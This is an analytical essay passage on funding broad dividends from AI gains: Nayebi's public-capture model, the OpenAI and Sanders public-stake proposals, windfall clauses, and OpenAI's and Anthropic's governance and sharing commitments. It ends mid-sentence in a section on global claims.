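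Data on income would be more informative than data on jobs. If AI is becoming a substitute for people in general, labour's share of national income should fall, and pay in exposed occupations should start to follow the price of AI. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, and has recently reached 44 per cent in US business outside farming. Across the whole US economy, the share is lower and has changed less.

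## How large a public claim a broad dividend would need

If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, governments could collect part of it and pay everyone a dividend. The amount they could pay depends on *AI rents*, the income of those who own AI systems and the machines that run them, and on *public capture*, the fraction of those rents the public receives through taxes, ownership or fees. In the United States, politicians and AI companies have discussed public stakes of 1 to 50 per cent.

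### A threshold for AI productivity

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before its earnings could fund a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult. Together, these payments would equal about 11 per cent of US GDP. Nayebi uses the payment as a yardstick rather than a recommendation, since the same money could pay for public services or tax credits.

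In the model, machines do a fixed share of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. AI makes machines better at their tasks but doesn't take over new ones. Tasks are complements, so human work stays valuable as machines improve. The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | US value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Productivity of machines at their tasks, compared with automation before AI | 1 at the start |
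| *b* | Payment to the public, as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture | 0.145 |
| *c* | Share of AI earnings that goes on running costs, safety and compliance | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily the economy can replace one task with another | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1)/σ | −0.52 |
| *A* | General level of productivity | 1.07 |
| κ | Value of all capital divided by yearly output | 3.3 |

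The public's share of AI earnings, after costs, has to cover the payment. If AI capital earns a fraction *R* of GDP, then Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R* must be at least *b*. In the model, *R* equals (γ × α)^(1/σ) × (*A* × κ)^ρ, so it rises as machines become more productive. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

Required γ = [*b* / (Θ × (1 − *c*) × α^(1/σ) × (*A* × κ)^ρ)]^σ

AI must be more productive if the payment is larger or costs are higher, but can be less productive if the public captures more or machines do more of the tasks. With the US values for α, σ, *A* and κ, the formula simplifies to about 3.65 × [*b* / (Θ × (1 − *c*))]^0.66.

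Because Θ is in the denominator, the required productivity is proportional to Θ^−0.66. Doubling public capture therefore lowers it by 37 per cent. The reduction is less than half because, in the model, AI earnings nearly triple when machine productivity doubles.

| Public capture | Required productivity | Share of GDP that AI capital must earn |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (US effective federal corporate tax) | 5.6 times | 190% |
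| 22% (Norway's business tax rate) | 4.2 times | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan's rate for large firms) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 27.5% |

The last column comes from the budget condition, *R* = *b* / (Θ × (1 − *c*)). AI capital can't earn 190 per cent of GDP. Even if it earned all of GDP, capturing 14.5 per cent of what was left after costs would raise only 5.8 per cent of GDP, about half the amount required for the payment. The formula still gives 5.6 because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed and doesn't cap AI's share of income at 100 per cent.

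On Nayebi's assumptions, AI could not fund the payment, however productive it became, unless public capture was at least 27.5 per cent. This strengthens the paper's main conclusion that institutions matter as well as capability. But it contradicts the paper's suggestion that a country could make up for low capture by waiting for better AI.

Nayebi also concludes that moving from low to moderate capture matters more than moving from there to full nationalisation. Raising capture from 14.5 to 33 per cent lowers the required productivity by 2.4, while raising it from 33 to 100 per cent lowers it by only 1.6. But at 33 per cent capture, AI capital would still have to earn 83 per cent of GDP, about twice the highest share that all capital has earned in developed countries. If AI capital earned half of GDP, the public would need to capture 55 per cent.

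A smaller payment of 5 per cent of GDP, or about $5,500 per adult, is much easier to fund. At current capture, the required productivity is 3.3 times, and AI capital would have to earn 86 per cent of GDP. At 33 per cent capture, these figures fall to 1.9 times and 38 per cent.

### How much the assumptions matter

The 60 per cent figure for costs is especially uncertain. Nayebi bases it partly on outside estimates of OpenAI's profit margins and running costs. If costs are 50 per cent, the required productivity at current capture falls to 4.8, and at 75 per cent it rises to 7.6.

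The government can still tax much of this money, though, because when an AI developer rents computing power, its payment becomes income for the data centre's owner. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware owners to receive nearly all income in the long run, so leaving them out would miss most of the taxable income. If the government could tax AI earnings without deducting any costs, current capture would be enough once AI capital earned 76 per cent of GDP, rather than 190 per cent. That would still be a very different economy from today's.

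The model's fixed list of tasks may understate how much AI can do. If machines could do 84 per cent of tasks instead of 42 per cent, the required productivity would halve. But AI capital would still have to earn the same share of GDP, so wider automation wouldn't solve the problem of low capture. The model also leaves out new jobs, which could reduce the need for a payment.

Finally, tax rates are a poor measure of public capture. The 14.5 per cent figure omits state taxes and shareholders' taxes on dividends, which would raise it, and subsidies to AI companies, which would lower it. Singapore taxes company profits at only 17 per cent, but its government can also spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its invested reserves. A high tax rate might raise little if companies booked their profits abroad or invested less. Nayebi's model leaves out such reactions, so it cannot be used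 to find the best rate.

### Why a monopoly would make the payment easier to fund

When a few companies dominate a market, they can charge more and earn larger profits, which a government can tax. In Nayebi's version of the model with few sellers, the extra profit as a share of GDP is θ/ε, where θ is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares and ε measures how strongly customers cut purchases when prices rise. Four equal companies give θ = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If ε is 1, the midpoint of a British government estimate, their extra profit is 25 per cent of GDP. At 33 per cent capture, this lowers the required productivity from 3.2 to about 2.6.

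The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The model applies the AI industry's mark-up to everything the economy produces, so by the same formula a monopolist's extra profit would equal the whole of GDP.

People could still be worse off in such a market. Suppose weak competition lets AI companies charge the average customer an extra $100 a year. A government that captures a third of that can return $33, so the customer loses $67. If the government captured all of it, it could return the full $100, but that would not help people who had stopped using AI because of the price.

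The loss may not fall on everyone. If a heavy user pays an extra $190, a light user pays an extra $10 and each gets $33 back, the light user gains $23. Poorer people might therefore do better from expensive AI and a dividend than from cheap AI alone, but only if the government collected the money and paid it out. Nayebi doesn't recommend concentrated markets, and warns that customers and governments could become dependent on a few suppliers. Nayebi instead advises finding other ways to raise revenue while opening the market.

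### The American proposals

OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposed a public wealth fund but did not settle how to fund it. By summer a more specific idea had emerged. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1 to 5 per cent of OpenAI's shares, which the company had reportedly been discussing with White House officials for more than a year. In July The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent stakes as well, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

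President Trump had already shown interest. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Trump planned to meet AI executives and promised that "the public will become very rich", as Zuckerman (2026) recalls in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

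Tech Times described Anthropic as "sitting it out", but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that Anthropic had supported the related idea of investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. A company that also sells other things would have to separate its AI business within 90 days. The tax would take half of each kind of share, so founders couldn't keep control by holding shares with extra votes. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

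OpenAI's offer would produce a smaller dividend. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put the company's value at $850 billion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would distribute about $2.1 billion, or about $6 for each of some 340 million Americans. The table applies the same payout rate to the other plans, using Sanders's estimate that a half share of the large AI companies is worth $7 trillion.

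| Plan | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every large AI company | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% of every large AI company | $7 trillion | $1,029 |
| A fund big enough for $12,000 per adult | $64 trillion | About $9,400 |

Even Sanders's fund would have to grow about ninefold to pay the amount in Nayebi's model. If the AI industry reached the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines, a half share of it would pay about $2,200 a person.

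The government now captures about $14.50 of each $100 of profit through tax. A 5 per cent public stake would entitle it to about $4.30 of what remains, raising public capture to nearly 19 per cent, still below the 27.5 per cent minimum in Nayebi's model. Sanders's stake would raise public capture to 57 per cent. Reaching 33 per cent would require a stake of about 22 per cent.

Altman's older proposal for a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent in shares, which Gardels describes, would build a large public claim more slowly. If the public fund kept all the shares, it would own about 5 per cent after two years, 22 per cent after ten and half after 27. The fund would eventually own far more than it would from a single gift of 5 per cent, but OpenAI's April paper didn't adopt the proposal.

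### Weaknesses of the Sanders plan

The $7 trillion estimate assumes that investors would value the companies just as highly after the public took half the votes. If investors valued them 30 per cent less, the payment would fall to about $720. The $1,000 estimate also assumes that the entire payout goes to cash payments, although Sanders hopes the fund will eventually pay for health care, education and housing too.

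The fund might have to sell shares to pay out 5 per cent a year, because fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. If it sold shares to cover the whole payout, its 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years, and the public would lose much of its voting power. The fund could avoid this if the companies paid dividends, but the companies would then have less money to invest.

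A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would lose half its shares. Some companies would probably stay just below the line. The tax would also apply to companies that grow past the line later, so investors in a promising start-up would have to expect to lose half their stake. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the bill would probably reach beyond the leading companies. A tax that began at zero and rose with a company's size would avoid the sudden jump.

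The plan does distribute wealth very evenly. The poorer half of Americans own about 1 per cent of publicly traded shares. If they own the same proportion of AI companies, they would give up about 1 per cent of what the fund took from American shareholders and receive half of its equal payments. Sanders also argues that the public has a claim on AI because developers trained it on the work of millions of people. That is a reason for some public share, but it doesn't show that the share should be half.

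Neither plan had got far by autumn. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, the day he introduced it, and by mid-August BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no co-sponsors or further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though the general idea had supporters in both parties. Axios called the talks about OpenAI's stake very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

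Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his plan, but that he thinks Americans consider it "a very good idea". That is a politician's impression, and a poll's result would depend heavily on its wording. More people might agree that the public should share in the wealth from AI than that the government should take half of the shares in AI companies, including shares held by their own pension funds.

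### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in an AI company may be reluctant to restrict it. Axios points out that the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models while it was discussing the stake. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose more than $4 billion.

Voters would barely notice, since their yearly payment would fall by about 60 cents. A small stake is therefore more likely to make officials go easy on a company that had done them a favour than to turn the public against safety rules. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win over the administration. A stake could also hurt rivals. David Sherman of the cloud company io.net objected that it would give one AI company a government stamp of approval.

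Supporters can reply that governments already profit from companies they regulate, through taxes. On the figures above, the government's tax share of OpenAI's future profit is more than three times what a 5 per cent stake would add. But tax applies to every profitable company, whereas a stake gives the government a reason to favour particular ones. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce the favouritism, but the government would then gain whenever they all raised their prices.

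Sanders would instead use ownership as a form of regulation. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that harm people. The President would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could come from one party. Some members would represent labour, privacy, public safety and expertise in AI safety. They would have a legal mandate to promote worker welfare, fair competition and the environment, as well as financial solvency.

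Public votes inside a company could stop a dangerous project before any regulator heard of it, which a tax collector has no power to do. But the commission would often have to choose between the public's interests as shareholders and its interests as workers or customers. Suppose an AI product would replace 100,000 workers and raise the fund's value by $50 billion. The bill's list of aims doesn't settle whether the commission should allow it, so the decision would depend heavily on who sat on the commission.

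A more cautious design would give an independent fund non-voting shares and leave safety to a separate agency. That would keep politicians out of the boardroom, though the government would still have money at stake. OpenAI's paper suggests another protection, since its fund could invest in many kinds of companies. If AI developers made up a tenth of the fund, a 10 per cent fall in their value would reduce the fund's value by only 1 per cent.

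### What if the shares are overvalued?

AI companies might be worth much less than investors think. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit while spending heavily on computing, and suggests that they may want a public fund partly as protection against regulation and competition. Because the United States runs a deficit, the government would have to borrow to buy shares, and it would lose money if their price collapsed.

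Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares. But if their value halved, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,029 to $515, and families who had come to rely on it would lose income. The bill would soften the drop by basing payments on the fund's average market value. It also forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, though a later Congress could change that.

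Norway's fund faces less risk of this kind because it turned oil revenue into shares in thousands of companies around the world. An AI fund would start with shares in one industry. It could sell some of them and buy shares in other industries, but the public would then have fewer votes in AI companies and gain less if AI succeeded.

By contrast, the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chip company Intel in August 2025, and the shares rose by nearly 400 per cent in less than a year. But one successful investment during a boom in chip shares is little evidence that AI shares will do as well.

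*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that either the promises about AI are hype and the stake is worth little, or they are true and 5 per cent is far too small to cover the damage. The argument that 5 per cent is too small is convincing. In Amodei's example, workers around the world could lose up to $15 trillion a year in pay while AI companies reached a value of $30 trillion. A 5 per cent stake in all of those companies, paying out 5 per cent of its value each year, would replace 0.5 per cent of the lost pay.

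The first half is weaker, because a worthless stake does little harm if it cost nothing and AI has not replaced many workers. Shares work as insurance because they pay most if AI companies become enormously valuable, which is when people are most likely to need the money. They also give the public a claim before there are any profits to tax. This is the best reply to the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, who wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM.", according to Axios. A profits tax collects nothing from a company that makes losses for ten years while its share price soars. Once the company makes profits, however, a tax can raise the same money without making the government a shareholder.

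### What other schemes would share

A wealth fund is one of several ways to spread the gains, and they don't all share the same thing.

| Scheme | What it shares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Income and collective ownership, plus decisions if the fund votes | Payments depend on share prices |
| Universal basic income | Income | Politicians can cut it or let it fall behind |
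| Universal basic capital | Income and personal ownership | Somebody has to provide the assets |
| Grants of computing power | Access | A fixed amount loses value as computing gets cheaper |
| Tax on capital | Income, if the government pays it out | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Tax on AI use | Income, if the government pays it out | May raise little in the long run |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Income and some control over the pace of AI | Keeps AI scarcer and more expensive |

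Basic income is a way of spending money, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. In the ten-person economy where the owner has 110 and everyone else has 10, paying each person 5 costs 50. If everyone pays a tax of 5, nothing changes. A 25 per cent tax on all income leaves the owner with 87.5 and the others with 12.5 each. A 50 per cent tax on the owner's income from AI leaves the owner with 65 and the others with 15 each.

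Universal basic capital would produce the same incomes as the last of these if the ten people owned half of the AI in equal shares, and the payments would be harder to stop. Growiec and colleagues warn that under a basic income, the owners of capital have an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital needs its own rule to stop people from selling their holdings. Otherwise those who needed cash most would sell to the rich, and ownership would become concentrated again.

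Companies might try to avoid either scheme by moving abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe one version of basic capital that would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company that moved its headquarters but kept its American customers would still have to contribute.

Grants of computing power, such as the basic allocation for every citizen that Huang and Manning propose, share access to the technology. Someone with a good idea could use the allocation to start a business, and others might rent it out. But its cash value could fall quickly. An allocation that rents for $1,000 a year would bring in only $100 if the price of computing fell by 90 per cent, although it could still do the same work. A fixed *share* of all computing power, which would be close to owning part of the hardware, would hold its value better because the allocation would grow as companies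 built more data centres.

What a government taxes matters as much as the rate. A *token tax* charges for each small unit of text that an AI model processes. It could reduce inequality at first, but if software's share of income shrinks as Growiec and colleagues expect, the revenue will shrink too. Revenue from taxes on chips, robots and other capital would last longer. Land is scarce and can't move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so even taking all of that would not fund a payment of 11 per cent of GDP.

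Taxes on consumption could raise large sums during the transition, since they discourage investment less than taxes on capital. They fall most heavily on poorer people, who spend a larger share of their income, unless the government returns the money in equal payments. Growiec and colleagues add that once AI does all essential work, these taxes could fail if AI systems used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

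Under a plan that Growiec and colleagues attribute to Larsen and others, governments would cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. The cap could also slow AI down, which appeals to people who worry about safety. But the revenue depends on keeping hardware scarce, so the policy that funded people's dividends would also make AI more expensive for them to use.

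## Whether developers have bound themselves to share

Taxes and public ownership stakes depend on legislatures, which may act late or not at all. A developer could instead bind itself now, while it has little to give away. Whether its promise is binding depends on what it would share, what event would oblige it to pay, who could enforce payment and who could change the terms. OpenAI's Charter, for example, does not specify any of these.

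### The windfall clause

The windfall clause would turn an AI company's promise to share enormous profits into a contract. O’Keefe and colleagues would set the payment by comparing the company's yearly profit with the output of the whole world. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band:

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
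|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 per cent of the profit.

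Today's AI start-ups are far from owing anything. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin at an annual profit of about $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A full year at that rate would bring in $67 billion, which would be below the threshold even if all of it were profit. A company with the $3 trillion in revenue that Amodei imagines, half of it profit, would owe about $71 billion at today's world output, or less than 5 per cent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call their rates preliminary.

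A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance that the company reaches the profits in their example and then owes the same sum every year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. They give a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year, but at exactly 10 per cent the cost is about $1 billion, which a large firm could still afford. They also argue that American courts would allow the promise, because courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they agreed to it.

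The expected cost of signing rises as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the expected cost would be roughly $400 billion, and its directors would struggle to defend that to shareholders. The clause therefore works best if companies sign long before anyone knows which of them will earn the windfall. The leading developers may already have waited too long to sign at a low expected cost.

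O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest reducing what a company owes under the clause if its taxes are already high. But a clause needs one company's consent rather than a political majority, and the money can cross borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way in case taxes cannot capture enough of a monopoly's profits. Because the clause is voluntary, the companies that most want to keep their profits will not sign, and investors may prefer them to companies that do.

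A signatory could also try to avoid paying. Suppose the company in the 2060 example split into two, each earning $2.5 trillion. Neither would reach the 20 per cent band, so together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A well-written contract would treat the two as one company, but it would also have to deal with inflated costs and profits moved to partners. O'Keefe and colleagues think that careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this but that the clause alone probably could not stop a company from deliberately breaking it. They also leave open who would distribute the money. That choice affects enforcement, because a charity that the company controls is unlikely to sue it.

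No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest, with a limit on its investors' profits.

### What replaced OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it created a company that could take outside investment. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

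OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns before the cap had produced any money for the nonprofit. In May 2025 Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Strong competition is a reason to think investors would never reach the cap, yet they gain from its removal only if they might have reached it.

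When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the business. Microsoft held 27 per cent (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025), and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

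To compare the two arrangements, suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff collect $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
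| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse off if OpenAI transforms the economy. The extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row by an unknown amount. OpenAI's defenders can reply that a company with capped returns might never have raised enough money to transform the economy, and that shares are worth something to the Foundation now.

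Owning shares doesn't oblige the Foundation to spend anything by a certain date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Foundation would grant $25 billion for health, curing diseases and protection against AI's cybersecurity risks, but that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, did not say over what period. That would be $5 billion a year if spread over five years, or $1 billion a year over 25.

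### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Delaware reviewed the revised plan to check that profit would not dilute the safety mission and that the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly in the deal.

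The written agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is much more binding than the Charter. Under it:

- the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them;
- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
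- the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.

The attorney general can take disputes over the agreement to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone. But its terms concern control and safety, and do not require OpenAI to pay out any share of its profits or the Foundation to spend any share of its wealth.

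The provisions protecting the nonprofit's control also have gaps. A notice period gives the attorney general time to object, but no power to veto. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares on which its control depends. The agreement also lets most directors sit on both boards, which means they have to supervise themselves. It requires only the chair of the safety committee and, within a year, one other director to serve the nonprofit alone.

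Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. This supports Weissman's main point, because the board's legal control was of little use when it could not keep the company running without its staff.

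### Anthropic's trust, founders and fund

Anthropic separates control from ownership more explicitly. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. They do not manage the company or set its strategy.

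The seven co-founders hold the other special share through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

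The trust's majority on the board is not a complete check on the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees get their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. Before the listing, the LessWrong user loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell how someone might dissolve the trust.

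None of this obliges Anthropic to share income. However, its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and in October the company committed 5 per cent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund.

The founders can keep their pledge without losing control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price. Together the seven own about 10 per cent of the company. If they gave away 80 per cent of that, they would own about 2 per cent and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Each could give away 98 per cent and keep a say over the controlling share, leaving the seven with about 0.2 per cent of the company.

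These gifts would be very large, but they would share income and not decision-making. They are also hard to enforce, because nobody can sue for the money unless the founder has signed a binding agreement with a particular charity.

The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. For every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2 per cent of the shares, but it does not have to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it controls the shares until the fund gives them away.

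Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that these promises, together with shares that employees pledge and the company matches, will dedicate roughly 20 per cent of its stock to the public good. If the founders' gifts make up about 8 per cent and the fund 5 per cent, the employee programme must provide the other 7 per cent. So most of the 20 per cent depends on which causes individual shareholders choose to support and when.

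The main commitments compare as follows:

| Commitment | What it shares | What triggers it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposed) | Part of a company's profits | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Whoever the contract names | The parties to the contract |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | All returns above the cap | Investors reaching the cap | The nonprofit and charity regulators | OpenAI, which removed it |
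| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Income from about 26% of the company | Dividends or sales of shares | The Foundation and charity regulators | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Control over the company's board and safety | In force since October 2025 | California's attorney general, in court | Both sides, in writing |
| Anthropic's trust | Decisions, through four board seats | In force | The trustees | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
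| Anthropic's fund | Income from 5% of the company | Anthropic's decision to give | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80% of their shares | Each founder's decision to give | Nobody, without a separate contract | Each founder |

### Why a company might keep shareholders at a distance

Companies that want to share their gains have a good reason to limit shareholders' power. If an ordinary company delayed a model for safety reasons and lost $10 billion in sales, its shareholders could replace the directors or sell to a buyer who would release the model immediately. They could also object to giving away $70 billion in stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as meant to protect against this kind of pressure.

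Investors do not necessarily lose by accepting such terms. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns.

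Keeping shareholders out also removes people who might make the founders keep their promises. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A worker who loses a job to Claude cannot sue under this rule, although the directors are supposed to consider that worker's interests.

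Special shares also do not release a company from its financial commitments. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Suppliers such as Google own shares without ordinary voting rights, but their contracts give them other rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing they have promised. OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A company with commitments this large needs fast growth whatever its directors believe, which makes it harder to slow down or give money away. Zinner gives no evidence that suppliers have used their rights to pressure Anthropic.

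Founders control Google and Meta through shares with extra votes, and neither company appears to have capped investors' returns or promised to give away a rising share of an AI windfall. In 2004, Google's founders wrote that they intended to devote about 1 per cent of the company's equity and profits to philanthropy, which would be about $1 billion on a profit of $100 billion. This was a statement of intent, and the rate did not rise with profits.

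Zuckerberg's pledge covers his and his wife's own fortune and does not bind Meta or its other shareholders. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives to causes they would choose, through a company they control. He told investors at the time that he expected to keep voting control of Facebook for the foreseeable future.

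## Whether "everyone" means a country or the world

Developers promise to benefit humanity, but most plans for sharing the money cover only one country. Altman and Pachocki want to give "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI, yet OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund is for American citizens, and Senator Sanders's larger fund would pay only people in the United States. Under these plans, most of the world would be able to use AI but would not share in its profits.

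Sanders's fund could pay out about $350 billion a year, or $1,029 per American. Divided among all 8.2 billion people, that would be $43 each. If it went only to the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day, each would get about $430, almost 40 per cent of a year's income at $3 a day. AI companies sell worldwide, so a dividend for Americans alone would come partly from what customers in countries such as Brazil and India had paid.

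### Who has a claim

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. It compares two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, although sharing them could have saved many mothers and babies. A Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free.

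Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people are entitled to more than an equal chance to buy the technology. Whether people also have a right to help govern it is a separate question. One of their arguments rests on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". They think an urgent need, such as medicine during an epidemic, can override an owner's exclusive control of a technology. They accept that this argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, so it supports a worldwide minimum better than it supports equal shares. Their other arguments could justify more than a minimum. For example, they argue that nobody chooses where to be born, and that inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world built up.

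One practical reason to start at home is that a government can tax the companies within its borders, has records of its citizens and answers to them at elections, while no world body can do all of this. But a government's ability to collect the money doesn't determine who deserves it. Nayebi likewise writes that a state does not have the sole moral claim to globally produced value just because it hosts or taxes an AI company.

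### Income that leaves the country

Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model through a number, ζ (zeta), the fraction of capital or AI services that foreigners own. With a single ζ for both, and before taxes and transfers, a country's residents receive:

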